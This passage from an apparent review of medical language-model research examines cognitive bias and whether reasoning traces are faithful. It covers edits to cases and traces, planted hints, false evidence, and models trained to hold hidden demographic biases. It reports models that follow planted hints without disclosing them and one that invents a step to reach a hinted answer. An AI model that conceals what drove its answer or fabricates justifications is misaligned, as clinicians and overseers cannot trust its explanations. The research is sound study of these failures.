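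The non-reasoning models did poorly, as they had in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, an earlier paper on the same test. It's hard to attribute the difference to the traces, because Shidara and colleagues gave the models a chain-of-thought prompt, so the non-reasoning models should have written steps too. Some of the reasoning models are also much newer than the non-reasoning ones, although DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a closer match.

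Two reasoning models can differ widely on the same question. On a question about a blood pressure reading taken on the forehead, where no valid reading is possible, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did not identify the problem, but GPT-5.1 did. The paper's main conclusion also compares strong reasoning models with weaker ones.

In mARC, 53% of the questions include an option to seek more data. If that option is usually correct, a model could do well just by being cautious. Including some questions where waiting for more data harms the patient would make this strategy fail.

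### A patient who insists

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind and defend it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o-mini play patients from the same 1,273 MedQA cases. In the neutral version, the patient gave a full and balanced account. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible wrong option and stressed whatever supported it, but did not withhold the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose one of four options.

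Zuo and colleagues also tried having the reasoning model o1-mini read the finished conversation and choose the answer. The table gives accuracy with a neutral patient and then with an insistent one:

| Model that talks to the patient | Same model answers | o1-mini answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% → 25.0% | 78.5% → 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% → 35.5% | 78.3% → 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% → 47.5% | 77.8% → 67.2% |
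| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% → 48.5% | 78.5% → 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 73.8% | 85.2% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 65.8% | 81.0% → 75.5% |

When o1-mini both talked to the patient and answered, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%. This was the smallest drop in the study, but o1-mini was also the most accurate model, and the study did not test a version of it without reasoning.

Of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, 81% matched the patient's own diagnosis, so it agreed with the patient in about 61% of all cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.7% of wrong answers matched. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the 33% expected if a model picked among the three wrong options at random. That baseline is probably too low, because the researchers had the patient believe the most plausible wrong option, which models would pick fairly often even without pressure from the patient.

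Letting o1-mini answer from another model's conversations raised accuracy with insistent patients for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues calculate that it recovered 99% of the accuracy that GPT-3.5 had lost, but most of that recovery comes from o1-mini being generally better at medical questions. With GPT-3.5's conversations, o1-mini still scored 14.8 points lower for insistent patients than for neutral ones. With GPT-4o's conversations, o1-mini was more accurate than GPT-4o for neutral patients but lost more accuracy when patients were insistent (12.4 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o).

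The contrast with o1-mini's own two-point drop suggests that bias enters during the conversation. The record o1-mini receives includes the other model's replies, some of which may already agree with the patient, and the other model may not have asked the questions that would have exposed the error. If so, a clinic that wanted the benefit of a reasoning model would do better to use it for the whole consultation, provided patients can tolerate slower replies.

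Prompting was much less effective. A step-by-step instruction to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models, by up to seven points, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.5 points in the other two. An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. But models were told to answer the final question with only a letter, so ordinary models could not write out steps just before choosing, while o1-mini could still reason in its hidden trace. The step-by-step result is therefore not strong evidence against CoT prompts.

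### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models' strength. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), annotators reviewed the traces of 17 models and marked errors in 1.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, but in 26.7% of those from Qwen3 Next 80B. All 17 models wrote full traces, so the presence of steps can't explain the difference. Rodman and Zwaan (2026), in an editorial summarized in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, point to growing evidence that apparent cognitive biases often reflect gaps in knowledge. If so, a model with more medical knowledge will be misled by fewer cues, whether or not it writes steps.

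*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) separated the effect of reasoning from that of model strength by switching thinking on and off in GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 30 vignettes about business decisions and measured how far an irrelevant change, such as an arbitrary number, moved each answer along a scale. GPT-5.1's answers moved by an average of 24% of the scale with thinking off and 30% with thinking on, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's thinking didn't reduce its bias either. The result might not hold in medicine, or for longer reasoning traces, since GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 thinking tokens per question. Still, it suggests that a newer model's resistance to bias comes from something other than thinking before it answers.

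The type of bias matters too. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models but showed no comparable advantage on other biases. Intermediate steps should help most when a fact in the case contradicts the misleading cue, as anencephaly contradicts a brain bleed. A model can't refute a frame this way, because "90% survive" and "10% die" are both true, so it has to infer that they mean the same thing.

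The content of the steps may matter more than their number. Kraishan added an instruction to the anchoring vignettes that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five vignettes, which longer thinking had not done, but five are too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.057).

The scoring method can also reverse a result. For most of the biases Kraishan tested, other than anchoring, the models tended to move in the opposite direction from people, as if they were overcorrecting. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction, but a study that counted only human-like errors would class the models as unbiased in these cases. BiasMedQA and mARC score only the chosen option, so they would miss cases where a model becomes less sure of the right diagnosis but still selects it.

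None of these tests measures how often cognitive bias would affect patients. Rodman and Zwaan note that a vignette written to provoke an error can show only that the error is possible. The annotated traces give a rough idea of how often errors occur. Annotators found a reasoning error in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. Anchoring was the most frequent cognitive bias, though process errors were more common overall. Annotators would have missed any anchoring that left no sign in the trace.

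## Editing the case or the trace

To test whether the steps in a trace produced the answer, an experimenter can edit the trace or the case and run the model again. For the 80-year-old woman with the embolism, a trace might include a creatinine clearance of 28 mL/min, just below 30, where the enoxaparin dose changes. If the dose depends on that step, replacing 28 with 82 in the trace should change the dose. If the trace follows the case, lowering her creatinine from 1.5 to 0.9 in the record should raise the clearance in the new trace to about 47.

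Editing the case tests whether the trace follows the case, while editing the trace tests whether the answer depends on the trace. A trace can follow the case closely without affecting the answer, or misread the case and still determine the answer. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have ignored the edit, corrected it, or taken it into account and correctly given the same answer.

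### Damaging a short trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the edits that later medical studies build on. They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters a CoT prompt and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It wasn't a reasoning model, and its traces averaged only four sentences. They damaged these traces in four ways:

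- cutting the trace short and asking for the answer at once;
- putting a mistake into one step and letting the model continue from there;
- rewording the opening steps and letting the model continue;
- replacing the whole trace with dots.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. Its answer depended on the 24% in the trace. When the researchers changed that figure to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

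The steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The model already got 82% to 96% of the science questions right without any steps, which left little for the steps to change. The rate on MMLU, which includes medical subjects, was much closer to the rate for school science than to the rate for algebra.

Steps can also determine a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On one set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on the steps more than in any other set except algebra. Equal accuracy with and without steps is therefore poor evidence that the steps had no effect on the answers.

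Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy. Filler did help in the experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, so the effect of extra computation may depend on the model and the task. Rewording the steps also made little difference. Lanham and colleagues warn that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and that each test can rule out only one way for a trace to be unfaithful.

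### Damaging medical traces

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. They used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the trace and 13 to the question. Damaging the trace barely changed accuracy, with a median change of about zero and 11 of the 14 models staying within 1.6 points of their original score. They call the traces largely "decorative", meaning that the written steps don't cause the final answer.

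But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. These are the shares of answers that changed in four of the models, next to the average change in accuracy over five kinds of damage:

| Model | Trace cut short | One step deleted | Neutral sentence added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 16% | −0.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 6% | 3% | −0.7 points |
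| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% | −1.2 points |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 12% | 5% | +0.6 points |

Adding a neutral sentence shouldn't affect the answer, so that column shows how unstable each model is. It changed Llama's answers slightly more often than removing a step did, which makes Llama's results hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B was very stable, yet cutting its trace short changed about one answer in six, so the missing steps, or the way the model rewrote them, evidently mattered for those questions. The accuracy figures don't show this effect clearly because some changes improved the answers and the average includes milder edits.

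The edits to the traces were also mild. After cutting a trace short, Xu and colleagues let the model continue writing, so it could replace the missing steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues asked for an answer immediately. Another edit shifted a randomly chosen number by up to seven. In a medical trace, that number could be a potassium level or the "2" in "Step 2". No edit inserted a false medical claim, such as the statement that a normal chest X-ray confirms an embolism, so the study can't show how a model would respond to a seriously wrong step.

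Their last test removed the CoT prompt from the nine ordinary open models. The prompt had lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points, and by 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This agrees with other results on prompted steps in medicine, but the test left out the reasoning models, so it doesn't measure the effect of built-in thinking.

### How reasoning models recover

A reasoning model may keep its answer after its trace is edited because it noticed the damage and fixed it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They took correct traces on problems in mathematics, science and logic, edited them at five different points, and had each model continue eight times. The edits included inserting wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and paragraphs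 from Wikipedia.

The models nearly always recovered from wrong steps inserted into their reasoning. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with room to reason after each one. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the original equation. A test of only the final answer would class this trace as decorative, although the model wrote new steps to correct the false one.

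Rewording the trace did more harm than inserting errors. The reworded versions kept the content but lost many expressions of doubt. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15% of a trace, but only about 8% of what the models wrote after the rewording. Several models also wrote traces about 60% shorter, and accuracy fell. The style of the earlier steps therefore affected how much checking followed. Lanham and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy from rewording, perhaps because their four-sentence traces contained little checking.

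The choice of problems probably made recovery easier. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved. A model twenty times that size could probably have solved them again from scratch after the edit. Medical errors may also be harder to repair than mathematical ones, because a model can recalculate a product but has to recall the correct fact to reject a false claim about a drug.

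An answer may also survive an edit because the trace contains redundant steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to other steps from which the model could recover the answer. Suppose one step in a trace supports a diagnosis of embolism with the swollen calf, another supports it with the recent surgery, and either would be enough. The diagnosis would change only if both were deleted, so a test that deletes one step at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

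*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem. The researchers test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps slightly altered, and ask for the answer immediately each time. When the earlier steps are altered, a step that merely duplicated them can show its own effect.

Inserting text into a trace can show more directly that its content influences the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) left the question unchanged and put a hint at the start of the trace, which the model then continued as if it had written the hint itself. Because the question is the same with and without the hint, researchers can attribute a change in the answer to the inserted text. As the title indicates, such text can shape the output.

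### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

The most prominent result in Xu and colleagues' study comes from editing the question. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to choose a drug to prevent acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea people can get when they climb too fast. It correctly chooses acetazolamide over dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. When the researchers change "acute" to "chronic", Llama still describes acute mountain sickness in its new trace and again chooses acetazolamide.

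Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. Acetazolamide has shown some benefit there too, so it is probably still the best of the four options, and Llama's answer is defensible. But Llama's steps are about the wrong illness. A good trace would have included the new disease and a different reason for choosing the same drug.

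Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 10,615 edits that changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or negated a phrase such as "reports". They checked whether the trace registered the change and whether the answer changed:

| Models | Registered, same answer | Registered, new answer | Not registered, same answer | Not registered, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
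| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

Their chain-decoupling rate is the share in which the trace missed the change and the answer stayed the same. The 72.9% figure covers only 11 of the 14 models because the team hadn't stored the edited traces of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

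Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither judged that the correct answer had clearly changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore reasonable in nearly all cases. The argument against the traces is that they did not reflect the edit.

The word-matching program behind the table doesn't seem to have inflated that failure. It searched each trace for the new word, or for any negation if the edit had added one. In a manual check, it caught 97% of the traces that reflected a change, but about half of the traces it flagged did not reflect one. A language model that judged meaning instead of words put the rate at 74.3%.

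The choice of edits is a bigger problem. About 60% of the edits changed the patient's age or sex, judging by how many questions each edit fitted. A trace need not mention the patient's sex when it is irrelevant. A model that gives a man and a woman the same correct answer, without mentioning sex, would pass a demographic swap test but count as decoupled here. Overlooking an age edit is harder to excuse, because the edit changed a middle-aged adult into either a child or a person of at least 75.

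Some edits also produced odd cases. Changing "presents with" to "does not present with" can leave a patient with no stated reason for the visit, which a model might reasonably treat as a typo. One clinician judged 27% of the edited questions invalid, but the other rejected only 6%.

A trace that clearly misses an important change may still be faithful. If Llama treated the question as one about acute mountain sickness, then a trace about acute mountain sickness accurately shows what it did. A doctor could use the trace to spot the misreading. The 72.9% is therefore better evidence that these models overlook details of a case than that their traces conceal how they reach answers.

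The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed and the edit was missing from the trace are more suspicious, because something in the edited question affected the answer but didn't appear in the trace. But the edit's meaning may not have caused the change. In all nine ordinary open models, adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a cousin's trip abroad, changed answers more often than reversing the condition's severity did. These rates come from partly different questions, but they suggest that almost any edit can change an uncertain answer. Both clinicians judged 10 of the 75 changed answers they reviewed to be harmful.

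Comparing the two reasoning models with Llama comes closest to testing the claim about reasoning training, since both are versions of Llama 3.1 with about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had a lower decoupling rate than Llama (51% compared with 72%), mainly because its answers changed more often without any mention of the edit. Its traces mentioned only 13.4% of the edits, while Llama's mentioned 16.5%. HuatuoGPT-o1's traces mentioned 4.3%, and its decoupling rate was 80%, which fell to 71% under the language-model judge.

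Longer traces have more room to mention a change, so these figures count against the idea that reasoning training makes a small model's trace follow the case more closely. They don't show whether the same is true of much larger reasoning models.

### Redacting the evidence

In their first experiment, Afolabi and colleagues tested larger commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then redacted one quotation at a time from the question and ran the model again. About 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer.

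They present this as evidence that the answer often doesn't depend on the steps. But they removed evidence from the case, not steps from a trace, and exam cases usually contain more than one clue. In their printed example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disease. The redaction removes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells would point to the same disease, so a doctor who had used all three clues would also keep the diagnosis.

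Afolabi and colleagues also compare two rates. The damage rate is the share of redactions that made a correct answer wrong, and the rescue rate is the share that made a wrong answer correct:

| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Damage rate | Questions first answered wrongly | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% |
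| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% |

Removing steps harmed answers more often than it improved them, although the paper concludes the opposite because the rescue rates are higher. For ChatGPT-5, a damage rate of 5% on 92 questions means about 4.6 correct answers lost, and a rescue rate of 31% on eight questions means about 2.5 gained, so accuracy fell by about two points. The same calculation for Claude gives a fall of between seven and eight points, which matches the 0.08 in the paper's table but not the 0.01 in its text.

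The rescue rates would be weak evidence in any case, because they are based on 8 to 14 questions per model. The researchers also didn't rerun the original questions, so it's unclear how many of the rescues would have happened without redaction.

The steps tested were also part of the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro always generates a hidden reasoning trace before it replies, so the steps it listed were at best an account of that trace. The experiment can't show whether the hidden trace determined the answer.

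### Comparing influence with mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure whether the facts that influence a model are the ones it mentions. They call these facts, such as a patient's vital signs, "concepts". GPT-4o lists the concepts in a case, then rewrites the case once for each concept, removing it and any clues that would let a reader infer it. The researchers then have the tested model answer every version 50 times to separate the effect of an edit from random variation.

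The effect of a concept is the difference between the model's answers before and after its removal. If $p(y)$ is the share of answers $y$ on the original case and $p'(y)$ the share after the removal, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_y p'(y)\,\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model answers embolism 90% of the time and pneumonia 10% of the time. If removing the swollen calf makes the split even, $D$ is about 0.51. If removing the patient's weight leaves the split unchanged, $D$ is 0. The researchers also count how often the model's explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the values of $D$, so a score of 1 means that explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. To get steadier estimates from few questions, the researchers use a statistical model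 based on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. None of these is a reasoning model, though all wrote steps in response to a CoT prompt. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. The 90% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The GPT models' explanations seemed relatively faithful about demographic details, since they rarely mentioned them and the details had little effect on the models' answers.

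Redundant clues can also lower this score. If the swollen calf and the recent surgery are each enough for the diagnosis, removing only one has little effect, so an explanation that accurately cites both looks unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest removing several at once.

Redundancy can't explain an influential fact that the explanations leave out, however. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses intravenous fluids and food. The model has to choose her long-term treatment, with options that include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. These are the results for three of the concepts in Claude's answers:

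| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept, yet none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Whether a patient is alert can reasonably affect where she should be treated, so using it wasn't necessarily a medical error. But a doctor who read the explanations would have no reason to expect different advice for a similar patient whose notes didn't record whether she was alert.

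## Planting a hint or a known bias

Matton and colleagues had to find out which facts influenced a model before they could check whether its explanations mentioned them. Other experimenters skip that first step by adding an influence to the question themselves, such as a sentence that names a wrong answer. They confirm that the model's answer changes, then read the trace to see whether it mentions the addition. The words "query embolism" in the referral letter could be used as such an addition.

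The general method comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who did not focus on medicine. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their written steps justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Chen's team tested reasoning models by putting an answer directly in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

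A model may ignore a hint or agree with it for independent reasons, and in either case a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be complete. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the answer changed when they added the hint.

### Answer position and explicit hints

Afolabi and colleagues tested both kinds of influence on the 100 MedQA questions they had used for redaction. To test answer position, they showed each model three solved examples in which the correct option was always B, followed by a new question. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87% to 97% when B was wrong and fell to 80% when B was right, the opposite of what the bias would produce. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but this isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, since the position had hardly any influence.

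Explicit hints had a very large effect. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" that named a wrong option:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

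Following the hint isn't necessarily a failure of medical reasoning. A student who found such a hint in an exam might reasonably assume the examiner put it there, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that it may be unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions to comply. Failing to disclose the hint is more worrying, because a doctor who saw only the explanation would take it for an independent opinion.

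Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of runs, counting those where it kept its own answer. It chose the hinted option in 41 of the 51 runs that mentioned the hint and in 39 of the 49 that didn't, so it was no less likely to follow the hint when it mentioned it. When the hint was right, Claude's accuracy rose from 89% to 100%, but none of its explanations mentioned the hint. Perhaps it mentions a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with the findings.

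The comparison used only visible explanations, which the prompt limited to two to four sentences, so it doesn't show that Claude's explanations are more faithful to its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hidden trace could have covered the hint at length, and so could ChatGPT-5's, if it produced one. Claude had at most 300 tokens for its whole output, which leaves little room for a separate trace, so its explanation may have been closer to its actual reasoning.

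### Seven kinds of hint

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with a wider range of hints:

| Hint | How it points to an option |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Claims that a clinical guideline or standard procedure supports it |
| User suggestion | Reports that the user favours it |
| Highlighting | Formats the option so that it stands out |
| Questionable source | Cites vague or unreliable information |
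| Structured meta-hint | Implies the answer through structure or metadata |
| Evaluation context | Builds a preference for it into the scoring |
| Prior response | Refers to the model's own earlier answer |

Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options, so every question had 14 hinted versions and one without a hint. Accuracy is the share of correct answers without a hint. The other two scores depend on how often a model switches to the hinted option. If it does so in $c$ of $n$ hinted runs, and the trace acknowledges the hint in $a$ of those $c$, then

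$$\text{resistance}=1-\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{acknowledgement}=\frac{a}{c}.$$

A model that switches in 20 of 100 runs and acknowledges it in 15 of those 20 has 80% resistance and 75% acknowledgement. The paper's printed formula for acknowledgement divides by all $n$ runs, which would give 15%, but the reported scores fit only division by the number of switches. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, reached up to 84% acknowledgement with above-average resistance. Under the printed formula, it would have had to follow at least 84% of the hints, so its resistance could be at most 16%.

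GPT-4o resisted hints better than the open models but acknowledged only 20% to 30% of those it followed. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, also resisted well, but Ji and colleagues excluded it from the acknowledgement score because it often declined to write out its reasoning. Acknowledgement averaged below 10% for structured meta-hints and for hints about the model's earlier answer, though the latter average rests on fewer cases because the earlier answer rarely changed the final one. Models resisted guideline hints best and acknowledged them most often. They may mention guidelines more readily than metadata because a guideline is a normal thing to cite in a medical argument, while metadata isn't a medical reason.

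The benchmark's name refers to a graph that plots safety, a weighted sum of resistance and acknowledgement, against accuracy. Ji and colleagues treat the 45° diagonal, where the two are equal, as the ideal. Every model fell below the diagonal, with accuracy higher than its safety score. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°.

This is a poor way to rank models because the angle depends only on the ratio between the two scores. A model with 95% accuracy and 90% safety would lie at about 43.5°, slightly behind QwQ-32B, despite scoring higher on both. A model with 40% accuracy and 50% safety would pass the diagonal. QwQ-32B was also the least accurate of the seven models, at 78.2%, which by itself moved it closer to the diagonal.

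Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to be less safe (correlation −0.53), but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Three reasoning models came nearest to the diagonal, but another, HuatuoGPT-o1, had an unexpectedly low safety score. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't guarantee that it will acknowledge or resist hints.

### False evidence and bare assertions

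A misleading sentence in a patient's record is more likely to be a false medical claim than a line naming option B. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two on 8,627 questions. One added sentence was fabricated evidence for a wrong option, for instance that new guidelines had shortened the minimum duration of a manic episode to five days (it is a week). The other simply asserted that the same wrong option was correct. The table shows how often each model chose that option:

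| Model | No added sentence | False evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces) | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion misled all three reasoning models more than the false evidence did. A model can check false evidence against its medical knowledge, but a bare assertion contains no medical content to refute, although the model can still compare it with the findings in the case.

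Linzmayer and Elhadad also reran questions without an added sentence, a control that several tests of demographic bias lacked. In these reruns, R1-14B changed 20.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but only 5.2% moved to the option that the false sentences would have named. The share that moved to that option was 69.4% with false evidence and 86.0% with the assertion. Random variation therefore explains very little of the effect.

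The effect of an assertion depended heavily on its supposed source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when the sentence cited an authority such as a guideline, 53 points more often when it cited nobody, and only 4 points more often when it attributed the claim to the patient. The result for authorities conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding that guideline hints did little harm. The studies used different models and wording, and either could explain the discrepancy.

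Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked 1,153 of the questions, all with unattributed sentences, for any mention of the added text. They looked at the trace and the visible reply separately. These are the runs in which the model chose the wrong option that the sentence supported:

| Model | Trace doesn't mention the sentence | Reply doesn't mention the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 208 of 1,779 (12%) | 743 of 1,779 (42%) |
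| gpt-oss-120b | 29 of 1,401 (2%) | 863 of 1,401 (62%) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI withholds the trace | 628 of 976 (64%) |

The two open models nearly always mentioned the sentence in the trace but often left it out of the reply. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini discussed Afolabi and colleagues' hints in their hidden traces. It also means visible replies can't be used to judge the hidden trace, or the reverse.

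GPT-5.4 often followed an assertion without mentioning it, but rarely did so with false evidence. After an assertion, 87% of its replies didn't mention it, and 61% of those gave the asserted answer. After false evidence, 52% didn't mention it, but only 2% of those gave the wrong option. If a reply didn't mention the false sentence, a doctor who didn't know what was in the record therefore couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the sentence or followed it.

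A trace counted as mentioning an assertion only if it referred to the assertion itself. The standard for false evidence was looser, because the trace only had to restate the claim, even as if it were the model's own knowledge. A doctor who read in such a trace that manic episodes need last only five days could look it up and find the error, but might not learn that the claim came from the patient's file.

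### Models trained to hold a bias

Demographic bias is harder to plant than a hint because it has to be in the model rather than in the question. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted it by training the model further. The term "model organism", borrowed from biology, means a model trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test methods for finding it.

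They started from Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, and trained versions with one of three biases. One chose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women whatever the evidence, one chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and one chose low doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the choice of answer and supplied no reasoning. At test time, a CoT prompt asked for steps, and another language model judged whether the steps used the patient's sex, age or race. The table covers only cases where the model chose the biased answer:

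| Planted bias | Versions tested | Traces that used the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% |
| Sex | 59 | 44% |
| Age | 43 | 9% |

The figure for sex is the easiest to interpret because these versions chose rheumatoid arthritis for at least 75% of the women and at most 5% of the otherwise identical men. The patient's sex must therefore have determined nearly all the biased diagnoses, but more than half of the traces showed no sign of this influence.

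The other two figures need more careful interpretation. The age-biased versions chose the aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients, but could also choose it for up to 30% of older ones. In a model at those limits, half of the aggressive choices for young patients would have been the same at any age. Even if its traces always reported when age affected the choice, they would cite age only about half the time. The actual traces cited it 9% of the time, which is still far lower.

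Race may have come up so often partly because exam questions rarely state it, whereas nearly every case gives an age. Wang and colleagues had to add race to the cases, where it would stand out. There was also a medical-sounding reason for using it. For a 35-year-old Asian man, one model chose the lowest dose on the grounds that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. Ancestry does affect how people process some drugs, so a reader could easily accept that step.

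It is still unclear whether a planted bias resembles one that a model absorbs from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues measure "naturalness", but by this they mean similarity to the original Llama. With the best training method, a judge could hardly distinguish the biased model's written solutions to arithmetic problems from the original's. Cruder methods reduced the age-biased models' accuracy on general medical questions by about a quarter. A model can pass these checks even if its planted bias works differently from one absorbed from ordinary text.

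Planted biases may differ from natural ones in how often they show up in a model's steps. The planted biases are very strong, while most demographic swap tests find small gaps. A bias learned from medical writing would also probably come with the arguments doctors use to justify it, which the model could repeat in its steps. Training on answers alone teaches no such arguments, so a planted bias might be less visible than a natural one. But a weak natural bias might affect only a few close decisions and leave even less trace. The experiment shows that a model can be strongly biased while its steps rarely reveal it, but the experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial reasoning models.

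### Is a trace that omits the hint unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues consider it one of the most serious failures when a trace omits a hint, because the trace then describes a decision process that didn't produce the answer. They describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. In its trace, the model gives an intermediate value of 0.8, which leads to 4. Lindsey and colleagues analyzed the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards, picking 0.8 because it gives 4.

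Zaman and Srivastava (2026) reply that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues mention this caution but maintain that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

Both sides can be right, because a hint can affect a model's reasoning in more than one way. Suppose the words "query embolism" lead a model to look for signs of a clot. It finds the swollen calf, connects it with the recent surgery and diagnoses an embolism. Those steps did produce the diagnosis, and the trace omits only why the model looked for a clot first. In the trigonometry problem, the model invented a step to reach an answer it already had. A test that only checks whether a trace mentions the hint counts both traces as failures.

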